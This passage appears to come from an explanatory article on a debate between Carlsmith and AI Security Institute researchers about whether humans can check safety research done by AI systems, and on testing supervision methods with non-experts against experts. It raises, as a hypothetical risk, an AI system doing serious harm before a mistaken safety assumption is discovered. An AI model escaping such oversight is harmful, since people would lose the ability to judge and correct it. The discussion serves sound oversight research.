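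Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the experimental part is so easy to evaluate. No experiment directly shows whether a powerful AI system will behave safely once it is in use, so someone has to judge what each result implies and then combine the results. These may all depend on the same mistaken assumption about how such models work, like diet studies that all ignore smoking. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like this. Physicists gave up the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves, after experiments failed to find it. But people might discover a mistake about a dangerous AI system only when the system did serious harm.

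Carlsmith accepts that combining experiments into a case for safety is partly conceptual work, which narrows the disagreement. He hopes that the first AI systems used as researchers will need so little of this work that people can do most of it themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to struggle even to check this work as AI models produce more research and use less familiar arguments.

Both propose testing methods of supervision on questions that experts can already answer. Non-experts would evaluate difficult research with AI help, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. If the non-experts did little better than they did alone, the method would be unlikely to help experts judge work beyond their own understanding. A large improvement would be more encouraging, but researchers could confirm it only on questions the experts could answer.
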